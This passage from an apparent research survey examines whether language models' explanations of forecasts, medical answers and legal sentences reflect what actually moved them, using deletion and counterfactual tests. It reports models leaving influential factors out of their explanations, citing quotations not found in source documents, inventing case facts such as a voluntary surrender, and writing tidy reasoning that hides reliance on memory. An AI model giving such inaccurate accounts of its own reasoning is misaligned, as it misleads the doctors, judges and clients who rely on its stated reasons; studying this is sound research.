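*Context or Knowledge* (2026) addresses the same question for a simpler report. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether or not the document in its prompt is relevant. It reports that the answer came from the document if the document supports it, and from its own knowledge otherwise. That report could be a record of how the answer arose, or a judgment the model makes afterwards by comparing the answer with the information available to it. One of the study's methods transplants stored internal activity between runs with identically worded questions and answers. If this changes the report, the report must depend on more than the visible words. Researchers could use the same method on two forecasts of 47% based on different articles.

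In the Eternis results, the reasoning correctly named the evidence the model had adopted on most questions with an inserted article, even though the model had probably formed much of its forecast before the reasoning began. After some deletions, the forecast seems to have changed while the model's explanation of it stayed the same.

Some influences on a forecast may not appear in a list of articles. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models instructed to forecast as if they knew nothing after a certain date. Models trained for long reasoning wrote the cleanest-looking reasoning, but their forecasts differed most from those of models that actually lacked the later knowledge. Such a model might list three articles as the basis for an estimate that came largely from memory.

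### Testing stated points directly

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked a forecaster how many points each article contributed and then tested every figure by removing the article. Several studies do part of this. Cao and colleagues built a system that states an odds multiplier for each factor. They checked the multipliers against later events and found that 73% had the right direction, but this tests accuracy rather than faithfulness to what moved the forecast. The ledger in *Forecast-Dojo* records directions but not sizes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) labelled 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by topic, such as injuries or recent form, and notes that mentioning a topic does not establish that it influenced the forecast.

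Other studies measure how evidence moves a model's forecast without asking the model to explain the change. *LEAP* calculates a leave-one-out contribution for each piece of evidence. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) gave small open models 1,613 pairs, each with a question and a news item, and compared the shifts in their forecasts with those of human forecasters. They found that the models changed their forecasts too little.

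Outside forecasting, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) had models decide whether two records describe the same thing and give numerical scores for what influenced the decision. The scores for individual words agreed only weakly with evidence from counterfactual edits. Zhou and colleagues used the closest method, checking stated reliance on an item by removing it, but the models' statements of reliance were limited to yes or no.

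A direct test could start with 200 yes-or-no questions, each with five news items. The yes-or-no format would ensure that the probability always refers to the same event, and asking about events after the model's training ended would ensure that the model can't remember the outcome. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that a retrieved news item may mix several events. An article that reports both a chief executive's resignation and record profits could push a forecast in either direction, so the tester would cut each item down to one event. The tester would also note which items repeat the same news.

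The prompt would ask for an estimate and, for each article, the probability the model would give if only that article were missing. Subtracting this probability from the estimate gives the stated leave-one-out weight. The model would also state what it would estimate with no articles, which the tester can check by deleting all five. A large error in that figure would suggest that the model had misjudged how much it relied on its own knowledge. All these figures belong in the final answer. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained to acknowledge influences in its reasoning scored 0.74 in the reasoning but only 0.50, which is chance, in the answer a user reads.

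The tester would then run the prompt in new sessions without each item, and without each group of items that share the same news. Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, instead describe a case with and without a factor in the same prompt and ask for both probabilities, because they expect models to be more reliable at comparing two cases than at estimating one. This is useful for building a forecast, but in a test of faithfulness the model would see the item the tester meant to remove, so its answer would be a second stated weight and not an independent measurement. They also warn that a model may overestimate a person's risk of disease only because a table lists some facts as "unknown", which is a reason to delete news items instead of marking them as missing.

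The stated weights and the measured leave-one-out effects should come from separate runs of the full prompt. When a run happens to produce a high estimate, the model will tend to state high weights, because it has a larger increase to explain. If the tester measures the effects from the same run, the high estimate raises those too, so the two lists agree partly by chance and a poor account could look good.

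Running each of the six versions of a prompt 32 times would take 192 runs per question, or 38,400 for 200 questions, which is enough to judge individual entries to within a few points. To estimate only the slope of measured weights on stated weights, it would be better to divide the same number of runs among 1,600 questions, with four runs per version, because noise in the measured effects averages out across questions. Forced answers could make the test much more efficient for open models. Sarfati and colleagues estimate a 50- to 70-fold saving, though a tester would first have to check that forced and ordinary estimates still agree after a deletion.

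To score direction, the tester could borrow a rule from Zhou and colleagues, who left an item unscored when removing it gave mixed results over four runs. Items whose measured effect is within the noise would not count toward the direction score. They would still be included when calculating the slope and mean error, so that a model couldn't improve its results by giving large weights to articles that have no effect.

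The tester could also delete random pairs and triples of items and check whether the list predicts the results. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one such test, which measures how well attribution scores predict the relative effects of different deletions. The test suits lists whose items are independent, because leave-one-out weights for overlapping articles don't add up. A tester who prefers reading-order weights could add the items one at a time, as *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) does with up to 16 pieces of scientific evidence, and record the change in log odds at each step.

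The most informative comparison would be between the forecaster's own list and a second model's guesses. The tester would show the second model the question, the articles and the finished estimate, and ask it to guess how far each article moved the forecaster's estimate. If those guesses match the measured effects as well as the forecaster's list does, the list may still be useful to a client, but it wouldn't be evidence that the forecaster has any information about its estimate that a careful reader couldn't work out.

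## Which clinical findings move a medical estimate

Findings in a patient's record are harder to delete separately than news articles, because they overlap and often share a sentence. If a paramedic gave fluids because the patient's blood pressure was low, a record without the blood pressure still mentions the fluids. Tests on medical questions therefore depend heavily on how researchers edit the record.

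### Removing one finding from an exam question

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to edit 30 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Each question described a patient and offered several answers. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each description, such as the patient's vital signs, and rewrote the question once per concept to hide that concept's value. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all old models by late 2026, then answered each version 50 times and explained their answers.

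The researchers measured the effect of removing a concept as

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)], summed over the answers y

where P(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after the edit. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a choice between two answers, an effect of 0.32 corresponds to a move from 50% to about 88%, or from 90% to about 60%. The measure is never negative, so it gives the size of an influence without its direction.

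GPT-4o also read each explanation and judged which concepts the explanation implied had influenced the answer. A concept's mention rate is the share of explanations that implied it had influenced the answer. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between its concepts' effects and their mention rates.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a probability. If a model gives an answer half the time, that answer's share of 50 runs will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Because measured effects can't be negative, this noise always looks like influence. With raw shares, a concept that had no influence would show an average effect of about 0.02 in a two-way choice and about 0.06 in a four-way one.

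Matton and colleagues reduce the noise with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates all the effects together. It assumes that

ln[P(y) / P(y₀)] = a + b × (1 after the edit, 0 before)

where y₀ is a reference answer, a sets the starting log odds for that question and answer, and b is the change the edit makes. The b's for concepts in the same category, such as clinical tests, come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown spread. If most clinical tests strongly affect the answers, the estimated spread is large and the model readily accepts another large effect. If few of them do, it treats a single large effect as partly noise. The mean of zero allows one test to favour an answer and another to count against it.

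A second hierarchical model estimates the correlations. It rescales the effects and mention rates within each question to the same spread, so the slope of a line fitted to them equals their correlation. In the model, each question's slope varies around a shared average, which is the overall score.

| Model | Medical questions | Social-bias questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) |
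| GPT-4o | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |

The ranges are 90% credible intervals, and they overlap too much to rank the models. All three scores on medical questions are positive but low. Clinical test results tended to have fairly large effects, but some appeared in most explanations and others in few.

The social-bias questions give only weak evidence for an answer, such as which of two people is incompetent. In one question, a rich man was checking the oven for a bake sale and a low-income man was asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. After the researchers removed the descriptions of the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the evidence was just as ambiguous. On five questions with clear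 answers, all three models scored 0.95, so the method can recognize a faithful explanation.

### A misleading explanation

One medical question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She insists that she is fat and refuses intravenous fluids and hospital meals. The question asks for the best long-term management of her condition. These are some of the results for Claude:

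| Concept | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read Claude's explanations would conclude that the woman's vital signs and her refusal of treatment led to the recommendation. Her mental status had a larger effect than any other concept in the question, but none of the explanations mentioned it. Claude's faithfulness score on this question was −0.27, though the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.22.

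What this example shows depends on exactly what GPT-4o removed. In the question, the woman "is alert and oriented and is noted to be anorexic". If GPT-4o removed that whole passage, it also removed the clearest clue to the diagnosis. Claude's explanations may have discussed her anorexia at length and still counted as not mentioning her mental status.

GPT-4o's explanations also rarely mentioned her mental status, but the three effects on its answers were only 0.02 to 0.04, small enough to be noise in the raw shares.

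A mention rate also measures only how often explanations mention a finding, not how much weight they say it has. The vital signs would have a mention rate of 100% whether every explanation called them minor or decisive.

### Later results with the same measure

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama 3 models, using 20 medical questions and 25 answers per version. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt and how they asked for an explanation. Across the 18 combinations of model and prompt, the medical scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.42, and only two had a 90% interval that excluded zero.

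Some of McMillan and colleagues' comparisons would matter for itemized accounts if they held up, but the intervals overlap in every case. When models answered first and explained afterwards, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.21 to 0.06, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rose from 0.14 to 0.42. Llama versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than those without that training (0.29 against 0.02 for the smaller model), though McMillan and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly reflect steadier behaviour instead of better explanations.

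They also found that less accurate models tended to have higher faithfulness scores. With no worked examples, GPT-4.1-mini answered 92% of the medical questions correctly and scored 0.17 for faithfulness, while the smaller Llama answered 44% correctly and scored 0.29. More accurate models may score lower for a reason unrelated to honesty. A model that knows the answer will probably still give it when any single finding is removed, because the other findings point to the same diagnosis. The measured effects of the findings are then all close to zero, so the score correlates mention rates with noise.

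McMillan and colleagues also note that, because the score is a correlation, a model can do well even if its explanations cite nearly every concept and no concept has much effect. The model that edits a concept and the model that reads the explanations may also interpret that concept differently. If a man is talking on the phone while walking down the street, the first may edit "the man's action" by removing the phone call, while the second looks for the walk.

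### Edits that produce impossible patients

The method assumes that an editor can change one concept and leave the others unchanged. Matton and colleagues removed medical findings instead of changing them because they found it hard to judge whether a new value was plausible or what it should imply. Even so, they report that the method does not always handle related concepts correctly. In the cheerleader's case, removing her blood pressure still leaves the mention of the litre of fluid she received on the way to hospital, and a doctor could guess from it that the pressure was low. They also had GPT-4o check whether its edited questions made sense, but it rarely flagged problems and sometimes flagged sound edits. In one social-bias question, GPT-4o changed the people's genders when it should have changed only their races.

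Cruder edits can produce contradictory patient descriptions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) prefixed 150 MedQA questions with a sentence giving the patient's race and sex. One edited question began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". MedGemma, a medical model from Google, changed its answer to that question under four of the six added descriptions. A tester who saw only the answers might blame bias, but the answers may have changed because the question no longer made clear who the patient was.

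Changing one vital sign can also make it conflict with another. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, changed one measurement at a time in the admission notes of 1,001 intensive care patients, drawing new values evenly from ranges such as "very low". The "very low" range for systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure with each heartbeat, is 1 to 70. A patient whose diastolic pressure, the minimum between beats, stays at 75 could then have a peak below the minimum. The "very low" range for heart rate goes down to one beat per minute. If a model gives an odd estimate for such a patient, it hasn't necessarily misjudged the vital sign.

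### What a changed vital sign does to the estimate

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues directly measured how changes in clinical findings shifted eight models' numerical estimates. Each model estimated a patient's probability of dying in hospital and the probabilities of four ranges of length of stay. The researchers multiplied each range's probability by its average stay and added the results to get an expected stay in hours. Raising a patient's heart rate from 89 to 120, for example, should increase both the probability of death and the expected stay.

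They tested each patient with the full admission note and with a short template that listed only age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs.

| Average over eight models | Full note | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality estimate moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Expected stay moved in the expected direction | 65.2% | 81.0% |
| Mortality prediction switched between death and survival | 4.4% | 21.9% |

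The same change had much less effect when the model could also read the patient's history, medications and examination. For six of the eight models, the average divergence in the mortality estimate with full notes was 0.06 or less. This could be reasonable, since a history of heart failure may be more informative about the risk than one pulse reading. It also means that a weight measured on a summary may not apply to the full record. If an itemized account attributes 15 points to a fast heart rate, for example, that could be accurate for the summary but far too high for the full record.

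Among demographic details, age changed the expected length of stay most. Sex and ethnicity had smaller average effects, but in some comparisons they changed the most likely range for up to 23% of patients. Where the differences were statistically significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter stays for women and for white and Asian patients. The models weren't asked to explain their estimates, so the study can't show whether they would have listed ethnicity among their reasons.

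Deb Purkayastha and colleagues counted changed answers, not shifts in an estimate. They compared questions with and without an added description, and the answers differed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Their rates for the six models average 36%, which should match the overall rate because each model had the same number of comparisons, so the two sets of figures may count different things. They ran the medical models at a temperature that allows answers to vary, and they had no paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed almost as many answers as swapping the patient's gender, so demographics may not explain all of the 20.3%.

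In another part of the same study, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a particular wrong answer correct, then answer the edited question. For instance, doubling a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg correctly doubled the dose of a blood thinner. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In 385 attempts, the model made a change that it said would lead to the new answer, but then didn't give that answer.

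Success rates ranged from 63.3% for MedGemma to 10.0% for a distilled DeepSeek model that answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly. Some target answers may have been impossible to reach, because the researchers always set the target to the first option that differed from the model's original answer. Still, a model that can't find a change that alters its answer may also have trouble reporting how much each finding contributed.

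### Deleting the passages a model quotes

A model's account of its evidence is easier to test when it quotes the record, because the tester can delete the quoted text without deciding where a concept begins and ends. Shen (2026) tested such accounts in *SAE-Audit*, using registered plans for clinical trials. Two models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, estimated the probability that a trial would stop early and, in a separate task, how many participants it would enrol. For each estimate, the models gave up to five pieces of evidence with exact quotations.

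Shen used a version of the comprehensiveness test described earlier. He deleted all the quoted passages at once, reran the model, and measured how far the estimate moved in either direction. As a control, he deleted the same number of random passages of similar length. Each task covered 250 trials.

For comparison, he ran the same test on a simple statistical model that detects concepts in the plan and multiplies the odds of early termination by a fixed factor for each one. A mention of specific drugs, for example, multiplies the odds by 0.65. Its explanation lists the five concepts with the largest weights, each with a passage where the model detected it.

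| Early termination | deepseek-v4-flash | GPT-5.6-terra | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after deleting quoted passages | 15.2 points | 10.9 points | 13.3 points |
| Average change after deleting random passages | 11.0 points | 9.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Estimate exactly the same after deleting quoted passages | 37% | 14% | 0% |
| Changes that went in the expected direction | 73% | 74% | 79% |

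Deleting the quoted passages mattered only slightly more than deleting random ones. When the two deletions had different effects, deleting the quoted passages had the larger effect in 61% of trials for deepseek-v4-flash and 57% for GPT-5.6-terra.

Even a correct explanation can fail this test. The statistical model lists exactly the factors it used, yet deleting their passages moved its estimate in the expected direction only 79% of the time. Removing a passage can remove several concepts at once, and 42% of the concepts the model cited also appeared elsewhere in the plan. The language models' 73% and 74% are therefore close to the statistical model's result, but their ratios are not close to its ratio.

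Noise could explain part of the gap in the ratios, because only the language models' estimates can vary between runs. Suppose the whole 11-point shift in deepseek-v4-flash's estimates after deleting random passages was sampling noise. Subtracting the squared shifts, as in the earlier correction for noise, would then give the quoted passages a real effect of about √(15.2² − 11.0²), or 10.5 points. This is approximate because it treats average changes as root-mean-square changes. Repeated runs of the unedited plan would show how much of the 11 points is noise.

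The 37% of identical estimates is less serious than it looks, because Deepseek-v4-flash gave only 14 different probabilities, all multiples of 5, and this rounding would often hide a real shift of 1 or 2 points. It would also make a stated weight of +2 impossible to check from single runs. Rounding would not explain an estimate that stayed the same without a passage the model had listed as worth 15 points.

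The accounts did better when the estimate was a number of participants. Deleting the passages that deepseek-v4-flash quoted typically changed its estimate by a factor of 1.67, compared with 1.33 for random passages. For GPT-5.6-terra the factors were 1.56 and 1.28. On a logarithmic scale, both models' quoted passages had about 1.8 times the effect of random ones, close to the ratio for the statistical model. This task may be easier to explain, since some descriptions include the statistical assumptions behind the planned enrolment, and a phrase such as "pilot study" in a title points to a small trial. By contrast, both models predicted early termination only modestly better than chance, so they may have had little definite evidence to quote.

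Across the two tasks, Shen could not locate 16 to 19% of the models' quotations in the plans, even after allowing for small differences in wording. Readers can't check these quotations, which is a fault in the models' accounts. The quotations also weaken the deletion test, because if a model loosely paraphrased a real passage, that passage stayed in the plan and could still influence the estimate.

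Deleting all the quotations together can't show how much each one contributed, and Shen did not ask for weights. A tester could extend the design by asking the model to assign points to each quotation, then deleting the quoted passages one at a time.

### Findings that matter in combination

Single deletions have their own limits when findings work together. The audit of medical diagnosis by Liao and colleagues looked for such combinations in five small open models. For each of 500 structured cases, the researchers showed a model every subset of eight findings and recorded its preference for a diagnosis:

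margin = ln P(diagnosis) − ln P(closest rival)

They then used the interaction formula given earlier to calculate the effect of each finding alone and the extra effect of each pair and triple. The models returned only the letter of a diagnosis, so the audit tests how they use evidence but not whether they could explain that use.

| Largest combination measured | Prompts per case | Share of the strength of the largest interactions | Invalid uses of evidence found |
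|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Two findings | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Three findings | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The last row includes all 11 invalid uses because doctors identified them by reviewing results from the three-finding search. The table therefore can't show what larger combinations would have revealed. Looking only at single findings would have missed all 11.

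The first row measures the effect of adding each finding alone. A leave-one-out effect also includes every interaction the finding takes part in, so that test might have detected some of the 11. It would not have shown which other findings were involved, and interactions with opposite signs could have cancelled out.

Five medically trained reviewers examined 130 of the strong interactions without knowing which model had produced each one. After discussion, they judged 111 medically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Many of the valid interactions lowered the margin for one diagnosis by supporting a rival diagnosis. For example, evidence of pneumonia can properly reduce the margin for asthma without being evidence against asthma. Others involved overlapping findings, or a medical history that made a symptom more informative.

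All 11 invalid cases were among the 20 that the researchers' software had flagged because a finding the patient didn't have seemed to support a diagnosis. The researchers had deliberately included many flagged cases, so 11 of 130 overstates how common such errors are. The flagged type made up only 2.5% of the interactions. If 11 in 20 of those were invalid, the overall rate would be roughly 1.4%.

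In several of the invalid cases, "no recent travel" raised a model's support for allergic sinusitis, an asthma attack or the nerve disorder Guillain–Barré syndrome. The reviewers, who saw the list of possible diagnoses, found no medical reason for the effect. The finding could reasonably support a diagnosis if its closest alternative were a tropical infection, which is less likely without travel. In other cases, skin findings supported influenza or a hernia.

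Some of these effects depended on how the researchers hid the other findings. When they replaced hidden findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them, suspicious interactions fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case for BioMistral but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. A suspicious interaction also didn't always matter to the full diagnosis. In one hernia case, for example, removing the skin findings strengthened the model's preference for hernia.

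Other findings had large effects that did not change the final answer. In one case, the record listed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. When the researchers removed this history, Qwen's margin for that diagnosis fell by 9.5, meaning its probability relative to the closest rival fell by a factor of about 13,000. Qwen still chose myasthenia gravis, so a test that recorded only the answer would have shown no effect from the family history.

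The travel errors would make good test cases for itemized accounts because general medical knowledge wouldn't suggest them. If a model listed "no recent travel" as raising the probability of an asthma attack by roughly the number of points it actually added, that would be good evidence that the model can report what moved its estimate, even though the entry is medically unsound.

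## Which facts move a legal judgment

Liao and colleagues needed doctors to judge whether a model was right to count a finding. In law, a tester can often look this up, because statutes and sentencing guidelines specify which facts count and sometimes how much. A fact in a criminal case can therefore have three different weights: the weight the law requires, the weight the model gives it in its stated reasons, and the weight it has in the outcome.

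Suppose a model sentences a man who injured his neighbour in a fight. Under Article 234 of China's Criminal Law, intentional injury carries up to three years in prison if the injury is minor and three to ten years if it is serious. The forensic report grades this injury as serious, and the model gives 40 months. Its itemized account attributes 28 of those months to the injury being serious instead of minor. A tester changes the grade to minor, reruns the model and gets 38 months.

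| Weight of the injury grade | How to find it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Legally required | read the statute | at least 4 months, since the maximum is now 36 |
| Stated | read the model's list | 28 months |
| Actual | edit the grade and rerun | 2 months |

This model misapplied the law and misdescribed its own behaviour. If it had listed 2 months, its account would have been faithful, but the new sentence would still have been unlawful.

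### How the law sets a weight

The weight of some legal facts changes abruptly at a threshold. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in Hunan who obtained RMB 50,000 by pretending to own timber. Fraud involving a "large" amount carries a sentence of up to three years, and a "huge" amount carries three to ten. Hunan's high court treats RMB 50,000 as huge. The man had confessed and been forgiven by the victim, and the court gave him three years, the bottom of the range. Raising the amount to RMB 60,000 would leave him in the same range, while lowering it far enough would move him to the one below. The amount therefore has no fixed weight per yuan, and the result of a test that changes it depends on which new amount the tester picks.

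Other facts change a sentence by a percentage. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) expresses Chinese sentencing practice as a formula. It starts from a number of months set by law, adds months for further harm, multiplies the result by adjustments, and keeps the total within the statutory range. For intentional injury, the adjustments in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms* (2025) include voluntary surrender, confession, compensation, a pardon from the victim and previous convictions. If surrender reduces a sentence by 20%, it removes 2.4 months from a 12-month sentence and 12 months from a 60-month one. It is therefore often better to measure the effects of these facts as percentages or on a log scale than in months.

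The limits of the range can also hide a fact's effect. Suppose the sentence before adjustments is 40 months, confession and forgiveness each take off 10%, and the court may not go below 36 months. Together they would bring the sentence to 32.4 months, so the court gives 36. If either fact is removed, the sentence is still 36 months, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, even though the two facts together took off 4 months.

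The law also requires some facts to have no weight. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, sort edits to criminal cases into those that should change the outcome, such as making an intentional act negligent, and those that should not, such as changing the defendant's wealth or education. They measure a model's actual sensitivity with two scores, invariance (how often its answer stays the same after the second kind of edit) and change alignment (how often its answer changes after the first kind). A high score on one alone is easy to get, since a model that never changes its answer has perfect invariance. Their formula for change alignment counts any change, including one to a wrong answer.

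*LLMs on Trial* (2025) also measures actual sensitivity, by regressing the logarithm of the sentence lengths models gave on labels describing each case. For the model GLM-4, 9 of 25 labels in one category had significant effects, and the study counts these effects as bias. Chance would produce two or three at the study's significance threshold.

### Editing one decisive fact

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to facts that should change the outcome. Its method, Juris Policy Optimization, trains small models to reason through the facts, statute, charge and sentence in Chinese criminal cases, in that order, and then predict the last three. The model first learns to imitate a larger teacher model's rationales through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct predictions, complete reasoning and consistency between the steps.

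Legally trained collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the injury grade, drug quantity or amount of money. The researchers counted how often the model's cited article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Changed as expected |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 43% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 61% |
| After the full method | 83% |
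| After the full method, with answer-first rationales | 60% |

The last row concerns rationales written backward from the known judgment. The teacher saw the court's decision along with the facts, and in early experiments it started from the decision and explained why the court was right. Kang and colleagues then required it to work forward from the facts, though it could still see the decision. Checking only accuracy would have missed most of the damage from switching back to answer-first rationales. The final model's score for sentence accuracy fell only from 0.551 to 0.522, but its rate of expected changes fell from 83% to 60%.

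In the test by Kang and colleagues, collaborators edited the facts of the case but not the model's reasoning, so the test measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to those facts. Kang and colleagues take the 83% as evidence that the reasoning drives the predictions. However, a model could predict a longer sentence directly from a worse injury and write reasoning that played no part in the prediction, so the test doesn't show whether the stated reasons are faithful.

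It also measures only whether the prison sentence changes in the expected direction, not by how much. An increase from 12 to 13 months when the injury is changed from minor to serious would presumably pass, though the law requires at least 36 months. If sentences vary between runs, about half of the random changes will go in the expected direction, so some of the untrained model's 43% may be due to chance.

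One sample answer in the paper may contain an error that a test of stated weights could catch. A man pushed his neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The answer starts from a baseline of about a year and reduces it to 10 months for voluntary surrender, which implies a stated weight of about −2 months. The court gave 12 months. The case facts printed above the answer don't mention a surrender. If the model was given only those facts, it invented the surrender, and a tester who tried to delete it from the facts would find that it wasn't there.

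### Verdicts that stay guilty

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, studied cases in which a model still convicts after an edit removes the legal basis for conviction. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts in one version establish the charge, and the other version changes one condition, such as an element of the offence or the defendant's culpability, so that the facts no longer establish it. The models answer only whether the facts establish the charge, so this is again a test of actual sensitivity.

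The published percentages imply that Qwen3-8B found the charge established in both versions for 617 of the 1,150 test pairs, and GLM-4-9B did so for 518. Changing a decisive condition therefore did not change the verdict in roughly half the pairs, though it may have made the model less certain.

Ordinary fine-tuning corrected 96% of Qwen's 617 pairs without spoiling its answers on the versions that did support the charge. But when Wang and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models cases from other collections with too little evidence to convict, the models still judged the charge established at least 94% of the time. Their confidence in guilt stayed high even when the text contained only an accusation. The models had probably learned to recognize the researchers' edits rather than to weigh evidence.

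PROSE adjusts some of the model's parameters so that unsupported guilty verdicts change while supported ones stay. It corrected 76% of Qwen's 617 pairs and 62% of GLM's 518 while keeping the supported verdict correct. On the other collections, both models still convicted on insufficient evidence 46 to 50% of the time. A tester who checks stated weights should therefore use more than one editing method, because a model can respond correctly to one editor's changes and fail on another's.

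### Sympathy and precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) measured what affected the outcomes and what the written reasons mentioned. They repeated an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run first on 31 US federal judges and then on 91 students. Each participant decided an appeal against a conviction for aiding war crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that the defendant's aid was "specifically directed" at the crimes.

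Some participants received a precedent under which the prosecution didn't have to prove this, which favoured upholding the conviction. Others received one that favoured reversing it. In one version of the case, the defendant deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while in the other the defendant ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

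| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of upholding the conviction when precedent favoured reversal | +15 points | −32 points | −22 points |
| Change when the defendant was unsympathetic | +35 points | +1 point | −6 points |
| Reasons mentioned precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| Reasons mentioned the statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Reasons mentioned policy | 16% | 63% | 0% |
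| Reasons mentioned sympathy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judges' reasons left out the factor with the larger measured effect on their decisions. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for that effect runs from 8 to 61 points. The result also doesn't show that any particular judge was influenced, because each judge saw only one version of the case. A tester can run a model on both versions, so this limitation doesn't apply to models.

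GPT-4o's reasons fit its decisions better, since it cited precedent and precedent affected what it decided. But it upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when precedent favoured upholding it, and still in 76% when precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a judge could properly depart from it. Precedent appears in 99% of GPT-4o's rationales, but that rate is a poor guide to how much weight precedent had.

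Changing the instructions produced clearer mismatches. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its rationales often mentioned the defendant's good conduct but dismissed it, and sympathy indeed had no significant effect. But the effect of precedent disappeared, even though 89% of the rationales still cited precedent.

When they instead asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, sympathy did have a significant effect, and the rationales never mentioned it. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. It describes GPT-4o as agreeing more often with the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did, but also as moving closer to the judges.

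Posner and Saran repeated the experiment in 14 more settings, including GPT-4o at other temperatures and newer models such as o4-mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, with mixed results. In 12 of them, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Sympathy had a significant effect in four of the eight settings where models read the full documents, and in one of those four the effect was reversed. GPT-4.1's decisions followed precedent at one temperature and went against it at another.

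Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it read summaries of the longest documents. But by their own description, the summaries covered only the precedent and the trial judgment. The sympathetic details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

### Simulated jurors

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as jurors in 500 invented US criminal cases. Each simulated juror had a background and a political score from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal), and decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert rated the severity of every possible verdict from 0 to 15. Wu then fitted

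reduction in severity = α + β₁z(emotion) + β₂z(remorse) + β₃z(fit)

where z means that the factor is standardized. Emotion and remorse are ratings of the statement from 1 to 5. Fit is the juror's political score multiplied by a score for whether the defendant's background appeals more to liberals or conservatives, so it is positive when the two match.

Fit had the most consistent effect. Its coefficient was significantly positive for a substantial majority of the models and never significantly negative, so defendants' statements helped more when the juror shared their political leanings. More emotional statements reduced severity for a modest majority. Remorse had no clear effect on about half the models. It reduced severity for others, such as the DeepSeek models, and increased it for Grok, possibly because the Grok jurors took it as an admission. In a comparison with 12 people and 25 cases,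 the coefficients were 0.173 for emotion and −0.168 for remorse. Wu left fit out of that comparison because nearly all the participants were political moderates.

Wu also fitted a formula that included products of the factors. For GPT-5.5, the coefficients were −2.79 for emotion, −2.97 for remorse and +4.69 for the two multiplied together. Wu interprets this kind of pattern as showing that emotion or remorse alone can backfire, while the combination helps. But −2.79 is the effect of emotion when remorse and fit are both zero, and the remorse ratings never go below 1. Suppose the emotion ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the products have one of 5. For a statement with a remorse rating of 3 and a neutral fit, one more point of emotion then changes the result by −2.79 + 4.69 × 3/5, or almost nothing. Comparing a model's stated weight for emotion with −2.79 would therefore be a mistake.

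The size of these effects also depends on the set-up. The prompt told each juror that its background might affect its decision, so the effect of fit partly reflects the model following the prompt. With the statement, GPT-5.4's verdicts became lighter in 8.3% of cases and harsher in 8.8%. Random variation could produce such an even split, and Wu doesn't report how often verdicts change when the input stays the same.

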